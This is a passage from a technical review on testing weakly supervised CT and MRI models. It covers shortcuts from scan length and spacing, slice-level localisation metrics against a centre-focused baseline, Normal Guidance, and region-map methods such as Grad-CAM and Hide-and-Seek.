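Hospitals choose the length and spacing of a scan according to the patient's condition. An emergency department may scan injured patients from head to pelvis in thin slices, while a clinic scans only the head in thick slices. If most haemorrhages in the training data come from the emergency department, thin slices will predict haemorrhage. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) lists scanners, protocols and differences in disease rates between hospitals among the known sources of shortcuts.

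A network can detect how many slices a scan has without receiving the count as an input, because shorter scans have more padding and a sum over slices grows with their number. Resampling to a common grid does not hide the original spacing, because thick slices have less noise and interpolated slices look blurred. Even an encoder that processes one slice at a time can pick up these differences.

Ariva and Fishman probably saw such a shortcut. When they split KiTS23 and TCGA-KiRC between the training and test sets, the test results were better than those for their own hospital's scans. The models appeared to recognise the style of the two collections, in which every scan shows a tumour. As a remedy, Ariva and Fishman prefer to collect positive and negative scans from the same site.

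Before training the image model, a developer can check whether slice count, spacing and thickness predict the label by training a simple classifier on those three values alone. Its AUROC should be near 0.5. For example, if 70 per cent of the scans with haemorrhage have thin slices and 30 per cent of the others do, slice thickness alone gives an AUROC of 0.70.

A high value means that the shortcut is available, but the network may not use it. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) makes the same distinction for features inside a network, where a vector may contain scanner information that the final classifier ignores. Testing whether the network uses the shortcut requires changing the scan length or spacing while keeping the patient the same.

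### Tests to run

The first test groups the test scans by slice count, and separately by spacing and by the length of body covered. For each group, the developer should report sensitivity and the false alarm rate at the threshold the hospital will use. AUROC within each group is not enough because it depends only on how the scans are ranked, and all long scans could score higher without changing their ranking. Each group also needs enough scans. If 50 healthy scans produce no false alarms, the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

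The same scan should then go through the model at several slice thicknesses. Scanners can often reconstruct one scan in several ways, so a hospital may already have suitable pairs. Otherwise, the developer can average neighbouring slices, as Soliman did in *Beyond Benchmarks* with 21 chest scans containing 126 nodules. The detector, again trained on marked nodules, found 57 nodules in the original scans, 52 at 3 mm and 33 at 5 mm. It found 52 when noise was added to imitate a quarter of the radiation dose. The sample is small and the detector missed more than half the nodules even in the original scans, but the design is easy to copy for a model trained with scan-level labels. The developer should report how many scans cross the threshold when only the thickness changes.

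To test a model on truncated scans, the developer can remove slices that radiologists marked as clean and compare the scores before and after. Removing slices 1 to 10 and 28 to 34 from the example keeps the whole bleed. With mean pooling, the blood-sensitive number would double from 0.71 to 1.41, so a model that is accurate on full scans could raise too many false alarms on short ones. Healthy scans need the same test, since their scores should not rise when slices are removed.

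Adding empty slices tests the opposite change. If 34 blank slices added to the example also have a value and a relevance score of 0, the mean falls from 0.71 to 0.35 and the attention result from 1.60 to 1.23. The usual remedy is to mask the padding by giving it a weight of exactly 0 and leaving it out of *S*. Masking should restore the original score. If it doesn't, that suggests an error in the code or an earlier layer that mixes padded slices with real ones.

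Finally, the developer can shuffle the slices. Max, mean and attention pooling ignore slice order, so if the encoder processes slices separately, the score should change by no more than rounding error. Smoothing and TransMIL use the order, so their scores should change. If their test-set accuracy stays the same, the model gains nothing from slice order, and a simpler pooling method would probably do as well.

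## Checking whether the right slices are highlighted

A model can score scans of every length accurately and still highlight the wrong slices. To check the highlights, a developer needs a number for each slice, slice-level labels to compare it with, and a simple guess to compare the model against, because many diseases tend to appear in the same part of the scan.

### Getting a number for each slice

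Most studies identify the highlighted slices from the attention weights, which the network computes anyway. TransMIL has a weight for every pair of vectors, so the Normal Guidance paper by Harvey and colleagues uses the weights that connect each slice to the extra vector for the whole scan, averaged over eight sets. Max pooling has no attention weights, so the paper counts how many of the 768 numbers in the pooled vector came from each slice.

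Attention weights sum to 1 even on a healthy scan, so some slices are always highlighted. Scoring each slice separately avoids this, because all the scores can be low on a healthy scan. Attention pooling has no effect when a scan has only one slice, so a developer can run the 34 slices of the example scan through the network one at a time to get a score for each. These scores may be less reliable, though, because the network was trained on whole scans or large parts of them.

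Shapley values measure how much each slice adds to the scan's score. In principle, the computer adds the slices one by one in every possible order and averages the change each slice causes. With 34 slices there are too many orders to try, so Teneggi and colleagues split the stack in half, calculate the value of each half, and keep splitting the halves that matter.

Suppose the model scores 1 whenever its input includes blood and 0 otherwise. In the example scan, both halves contain blood. Adding slices 1 to 17 to an empty input raises the score by 1, and adding them to the other half raises it by 0, so their Shapley value as a group is the average, 0.5. Slices that contribute equally should get equal values, so each of the 12 slices with blood would ideally get 1/12, or 0.083, and each slice without blood would get 0. Teneggi and colleagues highlighted every slice whose Shapley value or attention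 weight was at least 1/*S*, which is 0.029 here.

### Grading the numbers

The within-scan AUROC compares every slice that shows disease with every slice that doesn't. Harvey and colleagues compute it for each positive scan and average the results, so a scan of 1,000 slices counts as much as one of 100.

The AUPRC depends on the share of highlighted slices that show disease, so it drops quickly when many slices without disease rank near the top. A random ranking gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of positive slices. In Harvey and colleagues' three collections, that share was about 0.36 for head CT, 0.19 for chest CT and 0.10 for abdominal CT. An AUPRC of 0.25 is therefore worse than a random ranking would get on head CT, but more than twice what it would get on abdominal CT.

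Attention correctness is the total weight on the slices that show disease:

*y*₁*a*₁ + *y*₂*a*₂ + … + *y*ₛ*a*ₛ.

This measure and AUROC can give very different scores for the same weights. If a network gives each of the 12 slices with blood a weight of 0.031 and each clean slice slightly less, the ranking is perfect, so the AUROC is 1, but the attention correctness is only 0.37. If it gives slice 20 all the weight, the attention correctness is 1, but the AUROC is 0.54 because the other 11 slices with blood tie with the clean ones at 0.

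Teneggi and colleagues graded runs of consecutive slices instead of single slices. Their measure counts a bleed as found if the highest-scoring slice in some highlighted run lies within the bleed. They report recall, the share of bleeds found, separately for bleeds of different lengths. A network that highlights slices 16 to 22 of the example scan, with its highest score on slice 19, counts as finding the bleed, although it misses five of the bleed's 12 slices.

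### A guess that never uses the image

In their benchmark, Harvey and colleagues noticed that slices with blood often lie near the middle of a head CT. They turned this into the centre-focused baseline, which gives every scan the same bell-shaped weights:

*a*ⱼ is proportional to exp(−(*j* − *S*/2)² / 2).

In a scan of 34 slices the curve peaks at slice 17, which gets a weight of 0.40. Slices 16 and 18 get 0.24 each, slices 15 and 19 get 0.05 each, and the rest get almost nothing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the weights, so using this curve is the same as ranking the slices by their distance from slice 17.

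In the example scan, the bleed covers slices 14 to 25. Ranking slices by their closeness to slice 17, without using the image, gives an AUROC of 0.95. Slices 14 to 20 are closer to slice 17 than any clean slice, so they rank higher in all 154 of their pairs with clean slices. Slices 21 to 25 rank higher in 97.5 of their 110 pairs, counting ties as half, for a total of 251.5 out of 264. If another patient's bleed were near the end of the stack, in slices 28 to 31, the same ranking would be correct in only 28 of 120 pairs, an AUROC of 0.23.

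| Centre-focused baseline | Blood in slices 14–25 | Blood in slices 28–31 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| AUPRC | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Share of slices with blood | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Attention correctness | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both anatomy and geometry help the baseline. If a 12-slice lesion were equally likely to occupy any position in a 34-slice stack, it would include slice 17 in 12 of the 23 possible positions and slice 1 in only one. Long lesions therefore tend to cover the middle of the stack even if the disease has no preferred location.

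On the 21,744 head CTs in the benchmark, no method clearly beat the baseline on any of the three measures.

| Method, head CT | Attention correctness | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-focused baseline | 0.701 | 0.850 | 0.710 |
| Mean pooling (equal weights) | 0.359 | 0.500 | 0.359 |
| Attention pooling | 0.547 | 0.736 | 0.634 |
| Attention pooling with smoothing | 0.509 | 0.831 | 0.713 |
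| TransMIL | 0.435 | 0.792 | 0.659 |

The baseline puts nearly all of its weight on five slices in the middle of the scan, so its attention correctness of 0.701 means that those slices show blood in roughly 70 per cent of positive scans. TransMIL ranks slices better than plain attention pooling but puts less of its weight on the slices that show blood, so developers should report more than one measure.

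### Head, chest and abdominal CT

In the Normal Guidance paper, Harvey and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest CT for pulmonary embolism and abdominal CT for injury. They trained with only scan-level labels and used the same frozen encoder as the benchmark. The table gives the within-scan AUROC.

| Method | Head CT | Chest CT | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-focused baseline | 0.850 | 0.780 | 0.573 |
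| Max pooling | 0.286 | 0.461 | 0.453 |
| Mean pooling | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Attention pooling | 0.736 | 0.558 | 0.526 |
| Attention pooling with smoothing | 0.831 | 0.688 | 0.564 |
| TransMIL | 0.792 | 0.585 | 0.579 |
| TransMIL with smoothing | 0.823 | 0.654 | 0.582 |
| Attention pooling with Normal Guidance | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.663 |
| TransMIL with Normal Guidance | 0.869 | 0.869 | 0.634 |
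| Ceiling (trained on slice labels) | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.717 |

Plain attention pooling did worse than the baseline on all three body parts, and on chest and abdominal CT it was not much better than guessing. Smoothing closed most of the gap on head CT and over half of it on chest CT. On abdominal CT, the baseline was also weak. TransMIL scored only 0.006 higher, while the baseline's own score varied by 0.031 between splits. Only 365 abdominal scans had positive slices, so each test set contained about 60 of them.

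On head CT, the slices that supplied the maxima in max pooling usually contained no blood. The AUROC of 0.286 means that a slice without blood outranked a slice with blood in most pairs. Slices near the ends of the scan may be unusual inputs for an encoder trained on everyday photographs and so produce extreme values, though Harvey and colleagues do not test this.

These failures barely show in the scan-level AUROC. On head CT, plain attention pooling scored whole scans about as well as attention pooling with smoothing. Its scan-level AUROC varied by 0.009 between splits, while its within-scan AUROC varied by 0.052. On chest CT, the figures were 0.017 and 0.086. Two training runs can therefore score scans about equally well but highlight different slices. A developer who keeps the run with the best scan-level score, as Harvey and colleagues did, is not selecting for localisation.

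### Normal Guidance

Harvey and colleagues then tried to build the useful part of the baseline into training. Their method, Normal Guidance, pushes each scan's attention weights toward a single bell-shaped curve whose position and width depend on the image.

For each scan, the computer treats the attention weights as a distribution over slice positions and calculates its mean and variance:

μ = 1·*a*₁ + 2·*a*₂ + … + *S*·*a*ₛ,

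σ² = (1²·*a*₁ + 2²·*a*₂ + … + *S*²·*a*ₛ) − μ².

It then draws the normal curve with that mean and variance,

*r*ⱼ = exp(−(*j* − μ)² / 2σ²) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the values sum to 1. The training loss for the scan becomes

classification loss + λ · [*r*₁ log(*r*₁/*a*₁) + … + *r*ₛ log(*r*ₛ/*a*ₛ)].

The term in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the weights match the curve and grows as they move away from it, fastest where the curve is high and the weight is low. λ sets how much the term counts, and Harvey and colleagues used 1 throughout. Each update changes only the weights while the curve stays fixed, and a new curve is then calculated from the new weights.

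Suppose nearly all the weight on the example scan is split evenly between slices 18 and 22. The mean is 20 and the variance is 4, so the curve is 0.20 at slice 20, 0.18 at slices 19 and 21, and 0.12 at slices 18 and 22. The penalty lowers the two peaks and raises the weights of the slices between them. This makes sense for a bleed, which usually fills consecutive slices.

With Normal Guidance, attention pooling reached an AUROC of 0.871 on head CT, 0.866 on chest CT and 0.663 on abdominal CT, which was 0.021, 0.086 and 0.090 higher than the centre-focused baseline. Its AUPRC was also higher than the baseline's, at 0.744 versus 0.710 on head CT, 0.522 versus 0.481 on chest CT and 0.248 versus 0.222 on abdominal CT.

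Normal Guidance hardly changed the scan-level AUROC. With attention pooling, AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.925 on head CT, from 0.664 to 0.678 on chest CT and from 0.639 to 0.651 on abdominal CT. With TransMIL, it rose or fell by at most 0.007. All of these changes are smaller than the variation between splits.

The choice of penalty matters somewhat. On head CT, replacing the divergence with the squared difference between the weights and the curve lowered the within-scan AUROC to 0.834, below the baseline. Reversing the roles of *r* and *a* in the divergence gave a within-scan AUROC of 0.869, nearly the same as the original, and lowered the scan-level AUROC from 0.925 to 0.919.

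### What the ceilings show

Harvey and colleagues estimated the best possible result with their encoder by training a classifier directly on the slice-level labels. It classifies each slice using the frozen vectors of a window of neighbouring slices. The window is as long as the average run of positive slices: 12 slices on head CT, 35 on chest CT and 29 on abdominal CT. Normal Guidance came within 0.025 of this classifier's score on head CT, 0.005 on chest CT and 0.054 on abdominal CT.

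The ceiling is an estimate and depends on the encoder and the classifier. On chest CT, TransMIL with Normal Guidance had an AUPRC of 0.535, slightly above the ceiling of 0.528. An encoder trained on CT scans might also raise the ceiling.

The ceiling for classifying whole chest scans was only 0.700, so the frozen vectors carry little information about whether a clot is present. Yet the same vectors are enough to rank the slices within a positive scan with an AUROC of 0.87. A likely explanation is that the classifier recognises the part of the chest where clots usually appear, such as the level of the large lung arteries, and ranks those slices highly whether or not they contain a clot. Normal Guidance may do the same, and testing only on positive scans cannot rule this out.

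Normal Guidance may also draw the weights towards the middle of the scan. If a network starts training with equal weights on all 34 slices, the mean is 17.5 and the normal curve is about four times as high in the middle as at the ends. The first updates then favour the middle slices, and the network can learn what those slices look like. This can't explain all of the gains, because Normal Guidance beat the centre-focused baseline on all three body parts, but it could explain some of them.

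The results on the artificial Shifted Mean data fit this account. Each instance's vector contains no anatomy, so it gives no clue to its position. Normal Guidance did not help attention pooling, which had an AUROC of 0.541 with it and 0.546 without it. The centre-focused baseline scored 0.689, and a calculation using the true rule behind the data scored 0.884. TransMIL, which can use position, improved from 0.593 to 0.706 with Normal Guidance, but its results varied by 0.076 between runs.

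### Why an earlier study found no gap

Teneggi and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in 2022. On held-out RSNA head CTs, their scan-trained network found bleeds about as often as their slice-trained network, at every bleed length, whether they selected slices by attention weight or by Shapley value. All the networks did worse on short bleeds. On CT-ICH, the two networks again did not differ significantly, and the scan-trained network did slightly better with Shapley values, but only 36 of its 75 scans show blood.

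Harvey and colleagues found a large gap between the two kinds of training on the same RSNA collection. Their slice-trained model, which served as the upper bound, scored 0.896, and plain attention pooling scored 0.736. Several design differences could explain why the two studies disagree. The table also includes two other studies of head CT.

Castro-Macías and colleagues, who introduced smoothing, tested it on 1,150 scans. In *An end-to-end approach to combine attention feature extraction and Gaussian Process models*, Pérez-Cano, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the same number of scans and trained the encoder, attention layer and classifier together. Their classifier included a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

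| Study | Encoder | RSNA head CTs | How it graded slices | Position baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teneggi and colleagues | Trained on the CTs | About 21,700 | Recall and F1 for runs of slices | No |
| Castro-Macías and colleagues | Frozen | 1,150 | AUROC and F1 for slices | No |
| Pérez-Cano and colleagues | Trained on the CTs | 1,150 | Average weight of slices with and without blood | No |
| Harvey and colleagues | Frozen | 21,744 | AUROC, AUPRC, attention correctness | Yes |

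The frozen encoder can explain only part of the difference, because the ceiling classifier used the same frozen vectors as plain attention pooling and did far better. The vectors therefore contain information that attention pooling failed to use. Training the encoder doesn't guarantee good highlights. Pérez-Cano and colleagues reached a scan-level AUROC of 0.965, but the average attention weight was 0.023 on slices with blood and 0.016 on the others. They padded every scan to 57 slices with black images. For a bleed of 12 slices, an average weight of 0.023 puts 28 per cent of the total weight on the slices with blood, compared with 21 per cent if all 57 weights were equal. In 19 per cent of the scans, the black images had at least as much weight on average as the real slices.

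Teneggi and colleagues also computed the weights with sparsemax, which replaces the exponentials with *a*ⱼ = max(*e*ⱼ − τ, 0), where τ is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. If the relevance scores are 2 for the 12 slices with blood and 0 for the rest, each slice with blood gets a weight of 0.083 and every clean slice gets exactly 0. The usual formula would leave about 20 per cent of the weight on the clean slices. But if slices 20 and 21 have a relevance score of 3 and the others with blood still have 2, sparsemax gives those two slices all the weight. Their measure would still count this as finding the bleed, although the AUROC would be only 0.58. They did not compare sparsemax with the usual formula, so its effect on localisation is unknown.

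The grading probably explains a good deal of this. A bleed counts as found if the top slice of a highlighted run hits it, so a network can get credit for a bleed without highlighting most of its slices. Teneggi and colleagues also graded only the positive scans that the network detected, while Harvey and colleagues graded every positive scan. For each method, Teneggi and colleagues required a minimum number of consecutive highlighted slices, choosing the minimum that gave the best result on the validation scans: four for the slice-trained network, two for attention weights and three for Shapley values. This treats the methods equally but probably inflates all their results on those scans.

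The missing position baseline matters most for judging their result. A rule that always highlights slices 16 to 18, with the top score on slice 17, would find the bleed in the example scan. The attention correctness of 0.701 in the Tufts benchmark suggests that it would also do so in roughly 70 per cent of positive scans. Its recall would rise with the length of the bleed, because a run of 2 slices placed at random in a stack of 34 includes slice 17 about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for a run of 12. Better recall on longer bleeds is therefore not evidence that a network has used the image, and neither is a tie between two networks unless both clearly beat the rule.

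The effect of smoothing can depend a lot on the set-up. On head CT, Castro-Macías and colleagues found that plain attention pooling slightly beat smoothing, with a slice-level AUROC of 0.806 compared with 0.798. It was also slightly ahead with another frozen encoder, ResNet-50 (0.796 compared with 0.783). They suggest that smoothing helps less on CT because each slice has only two neighbours, while a patch of a microscope slide has many. However, Harvey and colleagues found a gain of 0.095 from smoothing on the larger collection. One difference is that Castro-Macías and colleagues trained an extra layer between the encoder and the pooling step, which may have given plain attention pooling better vectors. Neither study tested this explanation.

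The two conclusions about scan-level training can both be right, because a scan-trained network may often highlight the bleed and still rank the scan's slices poorly. Settling the matter would require testing both studies' networks on the same scans, with the same measures and the centre-focused baseline.

### Cases the averages leave out

None of the within-scan measures covers negative scans. A healthy scan has no positive slices, so its AUROC is undefined, and Harvey and colleagues describe the right attention pattern for such scans as an open problem. They apply the Normal Guidance penalty to negative scans too, which encourages a bell-shaped highlight even where there is no disease. Doctors would see these highlights on every false alarm.

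A model can also have a good average but perform poorly on bleeds in rare locations. Suppose a test set has 100 positive scans, and in 15 of them the blood is near the top or bottom of the head. One model has a within-scan AUROC of 0.87 in every scan. Another has 0.96 in the 85 typical scans and 0.36 in the 15 unusual ones. Both average 0.87, but the second would mislead doctors about the patients whose bleeds are easiest to overlook. The centre-focused baseline would average 0.84 if it scored 0.95 in the typical scans and 0.23 in the unusual ones.

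Some patients have several separate lesions. Harvey and colleagues counted runs of positive slices, ignoring gaps of up to three clean slices. More than one run appeared in 7 per cent of positive head CT scans, 17 per cent of positive abdominal CT scans and 35 per cent of positive chest CT scans, and some chest CT patients had seven runs. A single bell curve fits these scans poorly. If the attention falls half on slice 5 and half on slice 30, the curve peaks at the mean, 17.5, where there is no disease.

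For TransMIL, Harvey and colleagues therefore fit a separate curve to each of the eight sets of attention weights, so that different sets can follow different lesions. This scored higher than attention pooling with a single curve on chest CT (0.869 compared with 0.866) but lower on abdominal CT (0.634 compared with 0.663). These averages don't show whether the extra curves find a second lesion, because they combine scans with one lesion and scans with several, and the underlying networks also differ.

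There is no comparable evidence for MRI. The Tufts benchmark includes four MRI collections, but Harvey and colleagues tested them only at scan level, because only the RSNA head CTs had slice-level labels. The position baseline could be even stronger on MRI, because the researchers aligned every MRI scan to a 179-slice template, so a given slice number shows roughly the same part of the brain in every patient. But a centre-focused guess may do badly on covert infarcts under 1 cm across, and so may the network.

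### Building a small test set

A developer can check most of this with a modest number of labelled scans. Harvey and colleagues used slice-level labels from thousands of scans, but a hospital can learn a lot from 100 positive and 100 negative scans.

1. Choose the scans before looking at any highlights, and keep them out of training. Include a random sample of positive scans, then add extra scans with disease near the ends of the stack and with several lesions. Report the extra scans separately, since including them in the average would make rare cases look common.

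2. Ask a radiologist to mark the first and last slice of every run that shows disease. For a single bleed this takes two marks instead of 34 decisions. A second radiologist should check the ends of each run, where mistakes are most likely.

3. Decide which number to use for each slice, and fix any threshold or minimum run length on a separate small set of labelled scans. If the developer tunes these choices on the test scans, the results will look too good.

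4. Calculate the AUROC, the AUPRC and the attention correctness for each positive scan, along with the share of slices that show disease. Also record whether the top slice lies inside a lesion, because a hurried reader may look only at that one.

5. Grade the centre-focused baseline on the same scans. A stronger test is to take the highlight from another patient's positive scan, stretch it to the length of the current scan and grade that. If the borrowed highlight does as well as the patient's own, the model is pointing to where disease usually is.

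6. Subtract the baseline's result from the model's in each scan, and report the average difference with a margin of error. If the differences vary by about 0.2 between scans, 100 scans give a margin of about 0.04. That is enough to detect a gain like the one from Normal Guidance on chest CT, but too wide for the gain of 0.021 on head CT, which would need about 350 scans.

7. Split the results by the position and length of the disease, by the number of lesions, and by whether the model detected the scan. With 15 scans in a group, the results can reveal a serious failure but cannot show that the model is reliable.

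8. Run the model on the negative scans and compare the highlights with those on positive scans. If the weights peak at the same height in the body in both groups, the model is probably highlighting anatomy. A radiologist should look at the highlighted slices in every false alarm and note what is there, such as an artefact or a calcification.

The developer should repeat the test for several training runs, because the highlights can vary a lot between networks with nearly the same scan-level score. Beating the baseline is evidence only about which slices the model highlights. Checking whether it finds the disease within each slice requires outlines or boxes, and checking whether the highlighted slices produced the scan's score requires changing the input.

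## Checking the highlighted region inside the scan

Even with the right slice, a radiologist still has to find the bleed in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, where it may cover only a few square centimetres. Many developers therefore also produce a region map, which scores every part of a slice or volume and highlights the highest-scoring parts. The training labels still apply only to the whole scan, so they don't show where in the slice the blood is.

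### Three ways to make a map without region labels

Grad-CAM is the most common method for networks built from convolutional filters. The last filter layer of such a network outputs a few hundred coarse grids, each of which responds to one learned pattern. Write *A*₁(*p*), *A*₂(*p*) and so on for the values of the grids at position *p*. For each grid, the computer works out how fast the model's score rises when the grid's values rise, and averages this over all positions to get a weight α. The map is

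*M*(*p*) = max(0, α₁*A*₁(*p*) + α₂*A*₂(*p*) + …).

The map is as coarse as the grid of the layer it is computed from. Teneggi and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last filter layer of their head CT networks. For a slice of 512 by 512 pixels, that layer has 16 by 16 positions, so each position covers a square about 14 mm wide on a typical head CT.

Their second method, h-Shap, applies the Shapley calculation they used for ranking slices to regions within one slice. It splits the slice into quarters and runs the model on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quarters, filling the hidden ones with the average of the training images. If the model responds only to blood and the bleed lies in one quarter, that quarter gets a value of 1 and the others get 0. It then keeps splitting every quarter with a positive value until the squares are 64 pixels (about 29 mm) wide. To get a finer map, Teneggi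 and colleagues shifted the squares in 36 ways and averaged the results.

The third method scores small patches during training, so it needs no separate step to explain the model. In STAT, the report-trained model for chest and abdominal CT, Durugöl and colleagues divide each slice into patches 12 mm wide, which gives about 180,000 patches per chest scan. The network compares each patch with the name of a finding and gives it a similarity of at most 1. Log-sum-exp pooling combines these similarities into the scan's score for that finding. Training adjusts *r* from a starting value of 20.

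Suppose ten patches show a nodule and have a similarity of 0.6, while the other 179,990 have 0.1. With *r* at 20, the scan's score is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for a scan without the nodule. Mean pooling would raise the score by only 0.00003. The ten patches receive 55 per cent of the training update, so training mainly strengthens patches that already match the finding. This helps the network highlight a nodule, but does little to make it include the faint edge of a large lesion, because the strongest patches already produce the right scan label.

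### Grading a map

To grade a map, researchers compare it with a radiologist's outline, called a mask. The simplest measure is whether the highest-scoring point lies on the lesion. The Dice score measures the overlap between the highlighted region and the mask:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of highlighted region + size of mask).

An overlap score such as Dice is 1 when the highlighted region matches the lesion exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. Lesion detection F1 counts lesions instead of pixels, combining the share of highlighted regions that match a lesion with the share of lesions found. Some studies count any overlap as a match.

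Suppose the bleed covers 8 cm² on slice 20 of the example scan. The table grades three possible maps.

| Highlighted region | Best point on the bleed | Dice | Lesion detection F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 cm² spot inside the bleed | Yes | 0.22 | 1 |
| 64 cm², including the whole bleed, with the peak on the blood | Yes | 0.22 | 1 |
| 8 cm², half of it on the bleed, with the peak just outside | No | 0.50 | 1 |

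The small spot is in the right place but covers too little of the bleed, so a doctor could use it to find the bleed but not to measure it. The 64 cm² region has the same Dice score because it covers too much, marking a large part of the brain as blood. If the slice also contained a separate 1 cm² bleed that all three maps missed, F1 would fall to 0.67 for each map, while the third map's Dice score would fall only from 0.50 to 0.47.

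### Patch scores on chest CT

Durugöl and colleagues tested STAT's maps on 542 held-out scans from ReXGroundingCT, in which radiologists outlined 1,344 findings. The Dice comparison uses 50 of these scans. STAT and GLINT-CT were trained on reports, while VoxTell was trained on masks.

| Test | STAT | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best patch touches the mask | 37% | 0.3% for a random patch |
| Best patch is in the lung lobe named in the report | 61% | 20% by chance |
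| Best patch is on the side named in the report | 81% | 50% by chance |
| Dice, 50 scans | 0.137 | 0.282 for VoxTell, 0.128 for GLINT-CT |

The best patch therefore misses the finding in nearly two out of three cases, though it does far better than a random patch. A random patch is also a weak baseline. Fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom of the chest, so a rule that always pointed there would find many effusions without using the image. For each finding, developers should compare the model with a fixed point at the finding's usual position, like the centre-focused baseline for slices.

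STAT's image encoder was pretrained on 200 of the 542 scans, without their masks or reports. The best patch touched the mask for 44 per cent of findings on those scans and 35 per cent on the other 342. Pretraining may not explain the gap, because the figure was only 25 per cent on 300 further scans that were used to pretrain the encoder and, with their reports, to train the model. The sets probably differ in difficulty, and 35 per cent is the safest estimate for new scans.

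For small nodules, the best patch touched the mask 38 per cent of the time, but the Dice score was 0.05. Most nodules are smaller than a patch. A nodule 6 mm across covers 28 mm² of a 144 mm² patch, so highlighting only the right patch gives a Dice score of at most 0.33 on that slice. Each extra highlighted patch lowers the score further.

A high AUROC for patches can hide this kind of difficulty. On LIDC, a collection of chest CTs with outlined nodules, the AUROC for ranking nodule patches above other patches was 0.976, yet the top-ranked patch lay on a nodule in only 62 per cent of scans. In a scan with 180,000 patches, that AUROC means that a nodule patch ranks, on average, below about 4,300 patches without a nodule.

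The maps carry some information about size. For pleural effusion, the highlighted volume rose with the thickness stated in the report, with a rank correlation of 0.71, although Durugöl and colleagues never used sizes in training. They did use locations, training a finding's 128 best patches to match the lobe or side given in the report. Without this location training, the share of best patches on the mask fell from 37.3 to 35.6 per cent. Location training helped more when the query named a body part, such as "liver". The best patch then fell inside the right structure 58 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent without location training.

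### Grad-CAM and Shapley maps

Teneggi and colleagues tested whether networks trained on slice-level labels produce better region maps than networks trained on scan-level labels. They turned each map into a region with Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that best separates high from low values, and measured the region's overlap with radiologists' marks using pixel-level F1 (the same as Dice). No combination of network and mapping method was consistently best across the types of haemorrhage and the two test collections, CQ500 and CT-ICH.

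The comparison used only slices where both networks correctly detected blood, 1,162 from CQ500 and 130 from CT-ICH. This makes it a fair test of outlining, because both networks outline blood in the same images. But it leaves out every bleed that either network missed, and those are probably the faint and small ones. It also leaves out false alarms, so it does not show what the maps highlight on healthy slices.

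The marks in CQ500 are boxes, which limits how high the scores can go. A subdural haematoma is often a thin crescent along the skull, and if it fills a third of its box, a perfect outline has a Dice score of only 0.5. The result therefore supports a tie between the two kinds of training, but both could have produced poor maps.

Grad-CAM can locate brain tumours poorly on MRI in absolute terms. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compares maps from several classifiers with expert masks on 165 images, where the tumour covers 1.6 per cent of the image on average. With the best pairing of network and method, the map's highest point fell on the tumour in 25.5 per cent of images, and with many pairings it did so in under 10 per cent. For the Grad-CAM family, the share of highlighting inside the tumour ranged from 0.25 to 6.2 times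 what chance would give, so even the highest share was only about a tenth of the total.

Radiologists also misplace some findings, but less often than Grad-CAM does, according to the closest available evidence, which comes from chest radiographs rather than CT or MRI. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding, and that point fell inside the reference outline for 89 per cent of 520 findings. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 58 per cent with a convolutional network and 38 per cent with a transformer.

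### Testing each candidate region

A map may highlight several regions, only some of which show disease. Atad, Marka and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek Attribution*, test them one at a time. They look for metastases (cancer that has spread) in the vertebrae on CT:

1. A network trained without labels on 5,644 vertebrae turns one slice through each vertebra into a vector, and can redraw the slice from that vector.
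2. A linear classifier, trained on 565 vertebrae labelled healthy or malignant, estimates the probability of cancer from the vector. The computer shifts the vector to the healthy side and redraws the slice, which gives a healthy version of the same vertebra.
3. Areas where the original and the healthy version differ become candidate lesions.
4. The computer keeps one candidate, replaces the others with their healthy versions, and calculates the probability again.

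A candidate's score is the share of the malignant probability that it restores by itself:

Δ = (*c*₁ − *c*₀) / (*c* − *c*₀),

where *c* is the probability for the original slice, *c*₀ for the healthy version and *c*₁ for the slice with only this candidate. If *c* is 0.95 and *c*₀ is 0.05, a candidate with *c*₁ = 0.80 scores 0.83 and one with *c*₁ = 0.20 scores 0.17. Atad and colleagues keep candidates that score at least 0.5.

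The test set had 94 vertebrae from 17 patients. Fifty had blastic lesions (denser, brighter bone), 16 had lytic lesions (bone destroyed by the cancer), and 28 had both. Each table cell gives the F1 score for lesion detection, then the average Dice score of the detected lesions.

| Method | Blastic | Lytic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness threshold (Otsu) | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.33 |
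| Grad-CAM | 0.79 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.25 | 0.74 / 0.46 |
| MedSAM, a general outlining model | 0.64 / 0.44 | 0.67 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.37 |
| Difference from a healthy reconstruction | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.42 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

Grad-CAM often overlapped the blastic lesions but outlined them much less accurately than a simple brightness threshold, which needs no training. Fresh blood is also brighter than the surrounding brain, so a brightness threshold inside the skull is a natural baseline for haemorrhage maps.

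Hide-and-Seek clearly led on blastic lesions. Its lead on lytic lesions is less certain because only 16 vertebrae had them and Δ separated real lytic lesions from false candidates with an AUROC of 0.62. A second radiologist also agreed poorly with the first on lytic lesions (F1 0.51), so the reference is uncertain. On mixed lesions, Grad-CAM had the higher F1, and none of the differences from the strongest baseline were statistically significant.

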